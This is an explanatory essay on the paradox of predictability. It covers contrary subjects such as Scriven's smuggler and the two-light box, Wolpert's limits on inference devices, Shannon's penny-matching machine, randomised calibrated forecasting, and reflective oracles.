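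If both men are infinitely fast, the prediction switches endlessly between north and south. If only the officer is infinitely fast, he always wins, but against a very quick smuggler he may have to wait to make his prediction until the van is almost at the junction and it is too late to turn. Rummens and Cuypers think this hardly deserves to be called prediction.

They therefore require that the predictor commit to a prediction at a definite time, early enough for the subject to react, and that the subject be told the prediction. The smuggler can then falsify any prediction he hears, as the woman choosing between her hands can, without a computer and without knowing what information the officer has.

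This version works, but it doesn't refute Lewis and Richardson. They assumed that a contrary subject who hears a prediction will falsify it, and their objection concerned a subject who has to calculate the prediction himself. Rummens and Cuypers consider the difference unimportant because the smuggler does the opposite of the prediction in both cases. But in Scriven's case he can do so only if he finishes the calculation, and fixing the time does not guarantee that he will.

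Suppose both men start calculating at 10:00, the officer seals his prediction in an envelope at 11:00, and the smuggler chooses at noon. If their computers each perform 1,000 steps an hour, the smuggler has 2,000 steps and the officer only 1,000, so the smuggler can repeat everything the officer did and take the other road. If the officer's computer is ten times as fast, he has 10,000 steps before 11:00. Assuming that simulating a step takes one step, he can run through all 2,000 of the smuggler's steps and see which road the smuggler takes by default when his time runs out. The smuggler can't reproduce this calculation before noon, so the sealed prediction will be right. Speed therefore matters in the case Scriven cared about, but not when the officer has to announce his prediction.

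Dorst notes in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that a perfect predictor and a contrary device can exist in the same world unless the predictor makes a prediction about the device, the device receives it, and the device works properly.

Victor Gijsbers has argued that the paradox doesn't require revealing the prediction. As Takács explains in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Gijsbers holds that the subject only needs to be able to carry out the procedure that produces the prediction, and the failure then follows from Turing's proof about halting. This argument again relies on Scriven's idea that the subject can replicate the prediction, and it seems right about procedures with no time limit. But Takács infers that no deterministic system can ever be predicted, the same mistake that Lewis and Richardson found in Scriven. A program that prints "hello"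 and stops is deterministic and easy to predict. For a smuggler with a deadline, we would also need to know whether he can complete the procedure in time.

The strong form of Scriven's argument therefore holds only if the predictor has to reveal his prediction early enough for the subject to react. In that case, one contrary smuggler can defeat every possible officer. If the officer can keep his prediction to himself, the argument supports only the weaker claim that each officer could meet some smuggler he can't predict, and a better-equipped officer might predict that smuggler easily.

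An officer whose computer is no faster than the smuggler's may still be able to win by hiding his information as well as his prediction. Rummens and Cuypers point out that the smuggler can reproduce the officer's reasoning only if he has learned enough about the officer, which requires some earlier contact between them, direct or indirect. Scriven adds that the officer should save a secret source for a very large shipment, because once he acts on it, the smuggler may realise that the source exists and change his methods.

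## Laplace's predictor and the box with two lights

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knows every force in nature and the position of every object, and can calculate without limit. He thought the future would be as plain to it as the past. Yet such an intellect can fail to predict a simple box with a red light, a green light, a red button and a green button. Pressing the red button turns on the green light, and pressing the green button turns on the red one. If the predictor has to announce which light will come on by pressing the matching button, it will be wrong, even though it knows exactly how the box works.

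Scriven's smuggler needed enough time to work out the officer's prediction, but the box doesn't, because the predictor gives it the prediction. Philosophers agree that the predictor must fail but disagree about why. Some attribute the failure to gaps in the predictor's knowledge, others to the nature of physical laws or the limits of computation. The simplest explanation seems best, which is that the prediction helps cause the outcome it is meant to predict.

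### Popper's arguments against self-prediction

In 1950, Karl Popper tried to show that no machine can fully predict its own future, even if classical physics is true. Ismael notes that Popper wanted to make the indeterminism of quantum mechanics look less novel. Rummens and Cuypers find three arguments in his paper and think none of them succeeds.

Popper argued that a machine cannot describe its own act of describing, and that it cannot hold enough information about itself to make accurate predictions. A diarist who tries to record everything he does today has a similar difficulty, because writing each entry is another thing to record. Rummens and Cuypers reply that these are limits on what a particular machine can store and measure. Laplace's predictor can, by assumption, store and measure as much as it needs. This reply exempts Laplace's predictor from Popper's arguments without refuting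 them, and they would still apply to any real predictor. But a machine that cannot describe itself completely might still predict a great deal, perhaps including the colour of a light across the room.

Popper's remaining argument uses Gödel's result that a consistent formal system of a certain kind cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose somebody asks the machine at noon whether, at one o'clock, it will be able to tell if all the information it then has is consistent. Gödel's result implies that the machine cannot tell whether its information is consistent, and Popper inferred that it could not predict at noon whether it would be able to tell at one o'clock. Rummens and Cuypers suggest building a better machine, which prints an error message whenever it receives a mathematical question. At noon, this machine can correctly predict that it will print the message at one o'clock. The same fix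 does not work for the box, because a predictor that prints an error message has not named a light.

### Predictors inside and outside the world

Let *P* be the colour the predictor enters and *A* the colour the box shows. A correct prediction requires *P* = *A*, but the wiring makes *A* = not-*P*, so the predictor would need *P* = not-*P*, which has no solution. The same problem arises with any subject that hears its prediction and does the opposite. The outcome is still fixed. If the predictor enters red by default, the box will show green.

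Rummens and Cuypers explain the failure by counting equations. Let *U*₀ be the state of the world at some earlier time. In a deterministic world, *U*₀ fixes both the prediction and the light:

*P* = *g*(*U*₀)

*A* = *h*(*U*₀)

The functions *g* and *h* stand for whatever the laws of nature imply about the predictor and the box. An embedded predictor succeeds only if *P* = *A* also holds, which makes three equations in two unknowns. The first two equations already fix both unknowns, so nothing guarantees that the third will hold.

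An external predictor makes a prediction *P*\* that is not an event in the world. The prediction must satisfy *P*\* = *A*, which adds a third equation and a third unknown, so there is always a solution. If the embedded predictor presses red by default, then *P* is red, *A* is green and *P*\* is green. Nobody could build a box that does the opposite of what the external predictor predicts, because the box would need *A* = not-*P*\*, and since *P*\* = *A*, that would mean *A* = not-*A*.

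The predictor fails because its prediction is also the input to the box. Being part of the world would not be enough to make it fail, since a bystander who sees the predictor press red is just as much a part of the world and can correctly expect green. Rummens and Cuypers allow that an embedded predictor can succeed, since they accept that its equations sometimes have a solution.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested in 1968 that a deterministic world could contain a "book of life", a complete and correct account of a man's life that he could read without making it false. Rummens and Cuypers reply that such a book could exist only if every situation that arises from reading it has a fixed point, which would be a strange coincidence. There is no fixed point if, for example, the man always presses the button for the colour the book does not name, because whichever colour it names will be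 wrong.

### Does the predictor lack information?

In a deterministic world, complete information about the past is as good as information about the future. Ismael pointed out in 2019 that giving this information to a box that acts against what is predicted therefore resembles sending a message back in time. She borrows an example from the philosopher John Earman, in which a rocket can fire a probe into its own past. A sensor turns on a safety switch if it detects the probe arriving. The rocket fires the probe unless the switch is on, so it fires the probe if and only if it doesn't.

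Such stories are consistent only if something goes wrong every time. For example, a time traveller might slip on a banana peel whenever he tries to kill his young grandfather. Ismael thinks it would be surprising if ordinary deterministic physics, without time travel, needed accidents like these. Her solution is that no predictor inside the world could have complete information.

In Newton's physics, a predictor could collect facts forever without learning that it had all of them, because an object it had not accounted for might exert a force. In relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so information about distant events takes time to arrive. Suppose the predictor presses a button at noon and the box lights up one second later. A flash that occurs 200,000 kilometres away at noon can affect the box before it lights up, but nobody near the box could have seen the flash at noon. The predictor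 therefore never has information about everything that could affect the result.

Dorst objects that the predictor does not need to know the total state of the world, because it might guess correctly. He also describes a world where it could find out, based on John Conway's Game of Life. In the game, each square of a grid is full or empty, and simple rules set its next state from its current state and those of the squares around it. If such a world had clearly marked edges, an inhabitant might explore all of it and work out its complete state at some past time, but would still fail to predict a contrary box.

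Missing information also doesn't seem to be why the prediction is wrong. The bystander knows no more about distant flashes than the predictor does, yet he gets the colour right. Even complete information would not help the predictor, since *P* = not-*P* would still have no solution. Ismael's argument better supports a different conclusion, that determinism alone does not make a Laplacean predictor possible.

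Ismael's 2019 paper also gives a more convincing explanation. The past can affect the light only through the predictor's announcement, so the predictor would have to predict its own prediction before making it. In *The Open Universe*, Ismael gives the example of asking a computer whether the answer about to appear on its screen is "no". That computer cannot answer truthfully, although any other computer could.

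Ismael (2025), in *Author Response to Commentaries*, distinguishes this from ordinary measurement disturbance, such as a gauge letting some air out of a bicycle tyre. The tyre had a definite pressure before anyone attached the gauge, whereas the computer has no answer to report until it gives one.

### Laws as a summary of what happens

Dorst defends a solution that Ismael proposed in 2016 and later gave up. It relies on Humeanism about laws of nature, the view that laws are patterns in everything that happens, past, present and future. On this view, laws summarise events rather than make them happen. Dorst compares laws and events to a melody and its notes.

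The predictor's announcement and the box's response are among the events that the laws summarize. If the predictor derives "red" from what it takes to be the laws, and the box then shows green, those supposed laws cannot be a correct summary. Dorst concludes that the predictor must be wrong about the laws, because its own failed prediction helps determine what they are.

Dorst thinks nobody can explain the failure if laws already exist and govern events. He imagines that God has written down everything that will happen on a stone tablet, which you find in your garden. You look up which light the box will show, and somebody feeds your prediction to the box. The box shows the other light, so you must have misread the tablet, however often you checked it.

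In another example, Dorst imagines a scientist, Avi, who guesses the laws of nature and the total state of the world at some past time. Her envious colleague Trey plans to calculate what her guess implies about a contrary box and then feed the result to the box. Dorst argues that Avi should lose confidence in her guess when she learns of the plan, even though Trey's intentions seem to have nothing to do with the laws.

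Dorst accepts that this solution requires a theory of time on which the future does not exist yet. If the future already existed, the complete pattern of events would exist too, and a predictor could guess it. He admits that the best-known theory that meets this requirement looks incompatible with some of our best physics.

The box gives Avi a reason to doubt Trey's calculation, but she probably does not need to doubt her physics. Her guess has to be wrong only if Trey calculates its consequences correctly, and his calculation is part of the world he is calculating. To find out which light will come on, he must first find out what he will feed to the box, which depends on the result he has not yet reached. He may run out of time or make a mistake even if Avi's guess is correct.

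Dorst considers the possibility that a predictor inside the world cannot compute what the laws imply, but sets it aside because some deterministic laws are computable. However, a particular computer may still be unable to answer a computable question by its deadline. Dorst adds that a predictor could guess the result of the calculation. But the result is the colour of the light, and he also calls it "perfectly obvious" that the predictor cannot guess that colour correctly.

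The tablet requires no calculation, but it has the same defect as Goldman's book. Once God puts it where a reader will feed its contents to the box, the text helps cause what it describes. If the reader is accurate and the box works, any colour the text names will be wrong, so the failure doesn't require a misreading.

### Does the failure need an explanation?

Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, argue that the paradox can be resolved without denying that a perfect predictor is possible. They replace Laplace's predictor with an omniscient being that receives information from the future. This being calculates nothing, and the world need not be deterministic. Even so, it too would fail if it told the box what the box was going to do.

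They make the same point with a man who claims both that he correctly predicts you will have eggs for breakfast tomorrow and that you will decide against eggs when you hear his prediction. We can see that these claims contradict each other without any theory of physics.

Dorst concedes that there may be nothing more to explain but would prefer an explanation if one is available. Mathematicians often look for a proof that shows why a theorem is true, even when they already have a proof that it is. Similarly, we can easily see that an unstoppable force cannot meet an immovable object, but we learn more by finding out that forces have no maximum size.

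Garrett and Joaquin seem right that the general impossibility requires no new theory of laws or time. A perfect predictor might exist as long as it never had to tell such a box what it expected. We can still ask which requirement failed in any actual trial. Perhaps the predictor stayed silent or made a mistake, or the box broke. Each of these has an ordinary physical cause that an engineer could look for.

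Gijsbers explains the paradox by tracing it to Turing's halting proof. Stefan Rummens has replied that in some clear examples nothing is undecidable. The box is one of them, since anyone can easily work out which light a default answer will turn on. The predictor can store "green" in its memory as a correct private prediction, but pressing the green button would make that prediction false.

Gijsbers gives an example of his own that does involve undecidability. Rummens accepts that it is technically correct but thinks it too artificial to reveal much about predictions between people. Ismael also sees no need for a "detour through computational limitations". Even if someone could solve the halting problem, she could not reliably predict her own decision by simulating it, because she could use the result to decide differently. Ismael's argument seems right about revealed predictions, but not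 about the replicated kind that Scriven's smuggler needed.

### A rigged task, and free will

Syrakos (2023), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, argues that the puzzle disappears once we describe it without the word "predict". He imagines a tiny world with a row of five dominoes and a heavy block that can sit in either of two slots beyond the last domino. The first domino falls and knocks over the next, and so on. If the block is in the near slot, it props up the last domino, and if it is in the far slot, the last domino has room to fall.

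Someone then asks you to predict whether the last domino will fall, and tells you to put the block in the near slot to mean "it will fall" or in the far slot to mean "it will stand". You can't answer correctly, because the domino stands if the block is in the near slot and falls if it is in the far slot. The connection between the near slot and "fall" is a convention, and whoever set the task chose it so that you would fail.

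Syrakos concludes that the paradox has no implications for determinism or free will. He hopes that people are not physical systems and have free will, but he says that defying a prediction could not prove this, since two bulbs and some wiring can also defy one. He also criticises philosophers who use the paradox to reconcile free will with determinism, because he thinks they mistakenly infer from the predictor's failure that a deterministic world leaves some things open.

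Ismael (2016), in *The Paradox of Predictability*, suggests that our actions are free in a practical sense because we can act against what anyone tells us we will do. The box can do this too, so this ability can't be sufficient for freedom in any sense that matters much. But Ismael also makes the more modest claim that deterministic laws do not prevent people from defying predictions, and the box supports that claim because it is deterministic.

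Rummens and Cuypers agree with Syrakos that being unpredictable does not make an agent free, and add that a free agent can be predictable. If somebody predicts that a man will help his neighbour mend a shed, and he sees no reason not to, he can still help freely. They think people have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over predictions they hear. For example, a woman might go along with a prediction until she learns that the predictor is trying to manipulate her, and then do something else.

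This describes people better than the box does, since the box can only "leave it". It will not satisfy Syrakos, because in a deterministic world prior causes also fix whether she goes along with the prediction. He thinks any freedom compatible with this only superficially resembles what people normally mean by free will. The box cannot settle this disagreement about what freedom is.

### Wolpert's inference devices

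A predictor can fail even if nobody builds a contrary box. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proves similar results for any device that answers questions about the world it belongs to. Let *U* be the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow, and let *u* be one of them. Wolpert describes a device by two functions of *u*. The setup *X*(*u*) is how someone has configured the device, including the question it must answer. The conclusion *Y*(*u*) is its answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no.

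Suppose we want the device to find out some quantity Γ(*u*), such as tomorrow's temperature. For each possible value *K*, we can ask whether Γ equals *K*. The correct answer, *f*ₖ, is 1 if Γ(*u*) = *K* and −1 if not. The device infers Γ if, for every *K*, it has a setup *c* that guarantees a correct answer:

if *X*(*u*) = *c*, then *Y*(*u*) = *f*ₖ(Γ(*u*)).

This must hold in every history in which the device has that setup. A lucky guess in one history does not count.

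It follows that no device can infer its own conclusion. Let Γ be *Y* and let *K* be −1, so that the question becomes "Is your answer no?" The correct answer is yes if *Y* is −1 and no if *Y* is 1. The device would therefore need *Y* = −*Y*, which is impossible because *Y* is either 1 or −1. Ismael puts this same question to her computer. If we ask "Is your answer yes?" instead, the device will be right whatever it answers.

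The argument extends to two devices. Suppose that each can infer the other's conclusion.

1. Device 1 has a setup for the question "Does device 2 answer yes?" In every history in which it has this setup, *Y*₁ = *Y*₂.
2. Device 2 has a setup for the question "Does device 1 answer no?" In every history in which it has this setup, *Y*₂ = −*Y*₁.
3. In a history in which both devices have these setups, *Y*₁ would equal −*Y*₁, which is impossible.

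If people can set up the two devices independently, at most one device can infer the other. This holds even if neither is designed to contradict the other, because mutual inference would require device 1 to give the same answer as device 2 while device 2 gives a different answer from device 1.

The proof requires independence because otherwise the laws might never allow both setups in the same history. Wolpert also defines strong inference, which does not require independence. A device strongly infers another if it can bring about any setup of the other device while correctly answering questions about that device's conclusion. He compares such a device to Turing's universal machine.

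*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) states that no two devices, independent or not, can strongly infer each other, because device 1 could itself put device 2 into the setup that causes the conflict. Strong inference is also transitive, so if device 1 strongly infers device 2 and device 2 strongly infers device 3, then device 1 strongly infers device 3.

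Wolpert assumes very little physics. His results do not depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or the values of physical constants, and they would apply even to a device that could solve the halting problem. They also don't require the device to answer before the event, so they cover observation and memory as well as prediction. This is further evidence that the box succeeds mainly because the device's answer is part of the history it is answering questions about, and that light signals, computing power and the nature of laws have little to do with it.

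The results limit practical forecasting less than they may seem to. In Wolpert's sense, a device fails to infer a quantity if it lacks a guaranteed setup for even one value of *K*. Two weather services could therefore predict each other's forecasts correctly every day for years and still not infer each other, because somebody could have asked them the two awkward questions. Wolpert says Laplace was wrong only in a "limited sense".

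### A version with a single photon

Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues (2026), in *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control*, turn this kind of result into a design for a laboratory experiment. They prove a theorem and describe a compiler, a procedure that takes any predictor with a fixed deadline and produces an experiment that the predictor gets wrong. They also propose a way to run such an experiment with standard optical equipment, but the proposal includes no measurements.

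In the proposed experiment, a single photon enters a Mach–Zehnder interferometer, which splits its path in two and then recombines the paths in front of two detectors. A controller can adjust the phase of the light on one path. In the ideal case, a phase of 0 sends the photon to the first detector and a phase of π sends it to the second. The controller contains a full description of the experiment, which it obtains by Kleene's method for giving a program its own text. It runs the predictor on this description and then chooses the phase that sends the photon to the detector that was not predicted.

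The controller must finish before the photon reaches the phase adjuster. Wani and colleagues cite an existing control system for quantum computers that can process error signals and respond in 446 nanoseconds. With a controller that took that long, the photon would need a path of at least 134 metres in a vacuum, plus some extra length to let the phase settle.

Wani and colleagues say the obstacle comes from self-reference, not quantum indeterminacy, so the photon is not essential and the two detectors do the same job as the two lights on the box. The main difference is that somebody has to enter a prediction into the box, whereas the controller runs the predictor itself. They also stress that this is a worst-case result and that the same predictor may do well on almost every ordinary experiment.

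They argue that choosing at random would not help the predictor, because the controller reverses whatever answer the predictor produces. This is true of the copy inside the experiment, but a separate copy that used its own fair coin and kept the result private would name the right detector about half the time.

Wani and colleagues recommend an architecture they call "Gödel-safe", which prevents any analysis of the experiment's own description from influencing the result during the same run. The controller may still respond to sensor readings, and engineers may record the analysis or use it to adjust later runs. Current quantum error-correction systems already meet this condition because they respond to measurements and do not examine their own programs. Wani and colleagues warn that designers looking for faster responses might give future systems access to their own pending instructions,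 which could let self-analysis affect the result. A Gödel-safe design stops the experiment from using a prediction to make that prediction false, but the predictor must still be good enough to predict correctly.

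## Shannon's penny-matching machine and the use of chance

Scriven pointed out that a subject can protect himself from a predictor by choosing at random. A predictor can also use chance to protect itself from a contrary subject, as Claude Shannon's game-playing machine did in the early 1950s. Statisticians later proved that a forecaster who makes some random choices can stay calibrated even when an opponent is trying to ruin the forecaster's record, although a calibrated record may be worth less than it appears.

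### A machine that guessed left or right

Shannon, the founder of information theory, described the machine in a 1953 memo called "A Mind-Reading (?) Machine". Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) quotes its rules. The machine secretly guesses whether the player will move a lever left or right, and then the player moves it. The machine scores a point if the guess is right, and the player scores if it is wrong.

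Shannon's game is a version of matching pennies, in which two people each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. Shannon's player is a contrary subject because he scores only by defying the machine's prediction, but he doesn't learn the prediction until it is too late to use it.

The machine records whether the player won the earlier of the last two rounds, whether he then stayed on the same side or switched, and whether he won the later round. These three facts give eight possible situations. For each situation, the machine stores whether the player stayed or switched next on the last two occasions. If he did the same thing both times, it predicts that he will do it again. Otherwise it guesses at random. Suppose a player loses on the left, switches to the right and wins. If he stayed on the same side after the last two times he lost, switched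 and won, the machine predicts that he will choose the right side again.

Breazu, Volovici and colleagues rewrote the machine as software in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (2020), and needed only sixteen bits to store the player's habits, two for each of eight situations.

LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)* reproduces the memo's opening lines, in which Shannon calls the machine a simplified model of one by his colleague David Hagelbarger and describes its method of play as closer to Poe's than to von Neumann's. In Edgar Allan Poe's story "The Purloined Letter", a schoolboy wins all his classmates' marbles by judging how clever each opponent is and working out what such a boy would do next. John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory, showed that a player can avoid losing on average by choosing at random.

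### Results against people

Hagelbarger (1956), in *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, presents his machine as a step towards computers that adjust to a changing environment. He thought such computers might be valuable to the telephone industry because its customers' needs kept changing. *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports that the machine won 5,218 of 9,795 plays, or about 53%. A machine that guessed by tossing a coin would win that many of 9,795 plays less than once in a billion attempts.

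The machine could win more than half the time only because people don't choose at random, even when they try. The psychologist Louis Goodfellow found evidence of this in 1937, while working on a radio series that invited listeners to receive a sequence of colours or symbols by telepathy. Poundstone's *You Don't Need ESP to Predict Behavior* reports that when Goodfellow asked volunteers to invent five coin tosses, 78% began with heads. The radio audience sent in heads-heads-tails-heads-tails, or its equivalent in other symbols, almost thirty times as often as five tails, although a fair coin produces each sequence equally often.

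The two machines used what they learned about these habits differently:

| | Hagelbarger's machine | Shannon's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for each situation | A counter from −3 to +3 showing which move would have won more often, and whether the machine won its last two plays | What the player did on the last two occasions |
| Follows its memory | Always after two wins, and three times in four after one win | When the player did the same thing both times |
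| Guesses at random | After two losses | When the player did different things |

Shannon's machine used about half as many relays, the electrical switches that served as its memory, as Hagelbarger's. After much discussion of which machine was better, the engineers built a third to act as umpire and had the two play several thousand games. Shannon's smaller machine won by about 55 to 45, which Hagelbarger attributed to its agility. It discarded an old habit after two occasions, whereas a full counter in the larger machine took three to return to zero.

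When Breazu and colleagues repeated the contest in software, Shannon's machine won all ten 200-play matches, by an average of about 113 to 87. They then wrote a program that finds the longest stretch of recent play that has occurred before and predicts the next play from what followed it earlier. This program beat both machines in every 200-play match. The play of a pattern-seeking machine itself contains patterns, which a predictor with more memory can exploit.

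### How to beat Shannon's machine

The science writer William Poundstone says in *How Understanding Randomness Will Give You Mind-Reading Powers* (Mother Jones, 2014) that Shannon was the only person tested who could beat Shannon's machine. Shannon explained that he ran its algorithm in his head and did the opposite of what it would predict. This account is second-hand, and Poundstone gives no scores, but the method is sound. Shannon could replicate the prediction because he knew the rule and had seen every move it was based on. He also had only sixteen bits to keep track of, whereas Scriven's smuggler might run out of time to repeat the customs officer's calculations.

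Even this method doesn't win every round. Suppose a player has stayed put on the last two occasions in one of the eight situations. He can then do the following each time that situation comes up:

| His last two actions there | Machine's guess | What he does | His chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay, stay | stay | switches | 100% |
| stay, switch | random | switches | 50% |
| switch, switch | switch | stays | 100% |
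| switch, stay | random | stays | 50% |

After the fourth row he is back at the first, so he wins 75% of the time in the long run. He can't do better, because he is certain to win only after repeating himself, and taking that win breaks the pattern, so the machine guesses at random the next time the situation comes up.

The machine therefore avoids complete defeat because it sometimes guesses at random, and knowing its rule doesn't help Shannon predict those guesses. A machine that always guessed at random would win 50% of the time on average against anyone, including Shannon. Shannon designed his machine to exploit people who fall into patterns instead, at the risk of it losing more often than that to somebody who knew how it worked.

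### Mixed strategies

Game theorists call a rule for choosing at random, with fixed probabilities, a mixed strategy. Suppose the player goes right with probability *p*, and the machine independently guesses right with probability *q*. The machine's chance of being correct is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

If the player goes right with probability one half, the machine has a one-half chance of guessing correctly, whatever its strategy. If he goes right with probability 0.6, the machine can be correct 60% of the time by always guessing "right". When both sides choose right with probability one half, neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, and this is the game's only Nash equilibrium. The player can even publish his strategy, because he gains nothing by defying the prediction that he will go right half the time.

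Without chance, a player who tries to outguess his opponent never reaches a final answer, because further reasoning eventually returns him to the strategy he started with. Tian and colleagues describe a version in which the person wins by matching the program's choice and the program wins if they differ. If the person expects the program to repeat itself, he copies its last choice. If he thinks the program expects him to repeat himself, he expects it to avoid his last choice, so he also avoids it. With one more step of reasoning he does the opposite of the program's last choice, and with another he repeats his own last choice. A further step takes him back to copying the program.

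Real people reason only so many steps around this circle, and Tian and colleagues wrote a program that estimates how many. It also learns how a player's depth of reasoning changes after a win or a loss. The program beat 27 of 30 volunteers.

Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia (2015), in *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies*, point out that a player can easily avoid defeat by randomising his own moves, but may find it arbitrarily hard to recognise that his opponent's moves are not random, which he must do to exploit them. For example, the output of a good random-number program looks patternless to anyone who doesn't know its starting value, but anyone with the program and that value can predict every digit. So a predictor who finds no pattern in a subject's behaviour can't conclude that nobody else will find one.

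### A forecaster with a contrary opponent

Forecasters often give probabilities instead of simple guesses, and a common test is whether those probabilities are calibrated. In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proved that anyone who updates his probabilities consistently must expect to be calibrated. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, replied that no deterministic method, in which the record so far fixes the next forecast, is calibrated on every possible sequence of events. In a comment on the paper, Dawid gave a simple example of an opponent who defeats any such method.

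Suppose a forecaster announces each morning the probability that a certain shop will open that day. The shopkeeper reads the forecast and opens only if the probability is below one half.

| Forecast | Days with this forecast on which the shop opens | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 70 points |
| 49% | 100% | 51 points |
| 50% | 0% | 50 points |
| 70% | 0% | 70 points |

The shop opens on every day with a forecast below 50% and on no other day, so every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. Grouping the forecasts doesn't help if the dividing line is also at 50%, because the shop opens on every day in the lower group and on none in the upper group. As with Scriven's election candidate, no forecast comes true because the response jumps at 50%.

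If the forecasting method is deterministic and the shopkeeper knows it, he can apply it to the record and work out the forecast himself. Oakes's result therefore also applies to forecasts that nobody publishes. But like Legg's result about sequences of 0s and 1s, it shows only that each method fails on some sequence.

### Randomising between 49% and 51%

In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomises can get as close to calibration as he likes on any sequence of events. His opponent may know his method and whole record, but must choose each day's event before seeing that day's random draw.

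In the simplest case, the forecaster tosses a fair coin each morning to choose between forecasting a 49% and a 51% chance that the shop will open. The shopkeeper knows this, but he doesn't see the result until he has decided whether to open. If he opens on half of all days, he will open on about half the days with each forecast, so both forecasts will be wrong by only about a point. But if he opens every day, both will be wrong by about 50 points, so the forecaster has to watch his record and adjust.

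Dean Foster published a simple way to do this in 1999. The forecaster uses only the odd percentages from 1% to 99% and keeps a separate record for each. If one of them has been right to within a point, or he hasn't used it yet, he announces it. Otherwise, every forecast has been too low or too high by more than a point. The 1% forecast can't have been too high by that much, and the 99% forecast can't have been too low by that much, so there must be two neighbouring forecasts of which the lower has been too low and the higher too high. This is a version of the argument that the curve of voters' responses must cross the diagonal, except that the forecaster doesn't need a forecast exactly at the crossing.

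Suppose the two neighbouring forecasts are 49% and 51%. Let *A* be the number of openings on 49% days minus half the number of 49% days, and let *B* be half the number of 51% days minus the number of openings on those days. The forecaster announces 49% with probability *B*/(*A* + *B*) and 51% with probability *A*/(*A* + *B*), so he is less likely to use the forecast with the larger accumulated error. If *A* is 6 and *B* is 3, he announces 49% one time in three.

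We can measure his total error by *A*² + *B*², which starts at 45. If the shop opens, either *A* rises by half or *B* falls by half, depending on which forecast he drew. If it stays shut, these changes are reversed.

| | New total after 49% (1 time in 3) | New total after 51% (2 times in 3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop opens | 51.25 | 42.25 | 45.25 |
| Shop stays shut | 39.25 | 48.25 | 45.25 |

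As long as the forecaster is randomising between these two forecasts, the total rises by an average of a quarter each day whatever the shopkeeper does, so 10,000 days add about 2,500. That corresponds to an *A* or *B* of about 50, which is small compared with 10,000 days. After *n* days, the error as a share of the days is roughly proportional to 1/√*n*.

The method would fail if the shopkeeper could see the draw, because he would open after every 49% forecast and stay shut after every 51% forecast. It therefore requires that the outcome not depend on the number drawn. Weather meets this condition, but voters and bank customers don't if they react to the forecast they read.

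A looser test can hide the failure. Suppose the shopkeeper does see the draw, but an examiner counts forecasts of 49% and 51% together as "about 50%". If the forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between them, the shop opens about half the time and his record looks excellent. Perdomo's public forecaster is right on average in this sense. But anyone who relied on the forecast for a particular day would have been badly misled.

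In 1995 Sergiu Hart found a short proof of Foster and Vohra's result that connects it to matching pennies. He treated forecasting over a fixed number of days as a game against the opponent. If the forecaster knew the opponent's mixed strategy, he could calculate the probability of each day's event and announce it, rounded. Von Neumann's minimax theorem covers finite games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. It implies that a player who can secure a certain average result against any mixed strategy he knows in advance also has a mixed strategy that secures it without that knowledge.

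### What a calibrated record is worth

If a shop opens on alternate days, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of opening every day is calibrated, and so is one who correctly alternates between 100% and 0%. Only the second tells you which days the shop will be open. The quadratic scoring rule distinguishes the two, giving the first an average squared error of 0.25 and the second an error of 0.

Foster and Vohra's forecaster knows nothing about shops or shopkeepers and looks only at his own past errors, so his calibration is no evidence that he understands what he is forecasting. Sandroni (2003), in *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts*, proved that a much wider range of tests has this weakness. Suppose a test ends after a fixed number of days, and an expert who knew the true probabilities would almost certainly pass it. Then someone who knows nothing can also be almost certain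 of passing, by choosing his forecasts at random in a suitable way.

This applies to tests of a single forecaster. In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) show that if two forecasters compete and one knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify the one who does. Anyone judging a forecaster should therefore compare him with others forecasting the same events.

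### An oracle that randomises when it has to

Chance can also help with the diagonal argument about programs. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of a certain kind in one step. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, describe one that answers questions about programs that can toss coins and consult the same oracle. Each question names a program *M* and a probability *p*, and asks whether *M* outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*. The oracle must follow these rules:

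- If *M* outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*, it answers yes.
- If *M* outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − *p*, it answers no.
- In all other cases, it may answer at random, with any fixed probability of yes.

If *M* always finishes with a 0 or a 1, the third rule applies only when its probability of outputting 1 is exactly *p*.

A contrary program asks the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than one half. It outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability *a*, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *a*.

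1. If 1 − *a* is greater than one half, the oracle must always answer yes. Then *a* is 1 and 1 − *a* is 0, which is a contradiction.
2. If 1 − *a* is less than one half, the oracle must always answer no. Then *a* is 0 and 1 − *a* is 1, another contradiction.
3. So 1 − *a* is exactly one half, and the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin.

The program always does the opposite of what the oracle answers, yet the oracle never breaks its rules. The oracle is asked about the probability, before it answers, that the program will output 1, and that probability is one half. Turing's halting checker cannot avoid contradiction this way, because it must give one definite answer. The shopkeeper made the forecasts fail by seeing each draw. The program also sees the draw, but this does not make the oracle fail, because nobody scores the oracle separately on the occasions when it answered yes.

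Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists, using a generalisation of the fixed-point theorem behind Simon's election result. That theorem requires a continuous response, which randomising provides. As the oracle's probability of answering yes rises from 0 to 1, the contrary program's probability of outputting 1 falls smoothly from 1 to 0, so it must pass through one half.

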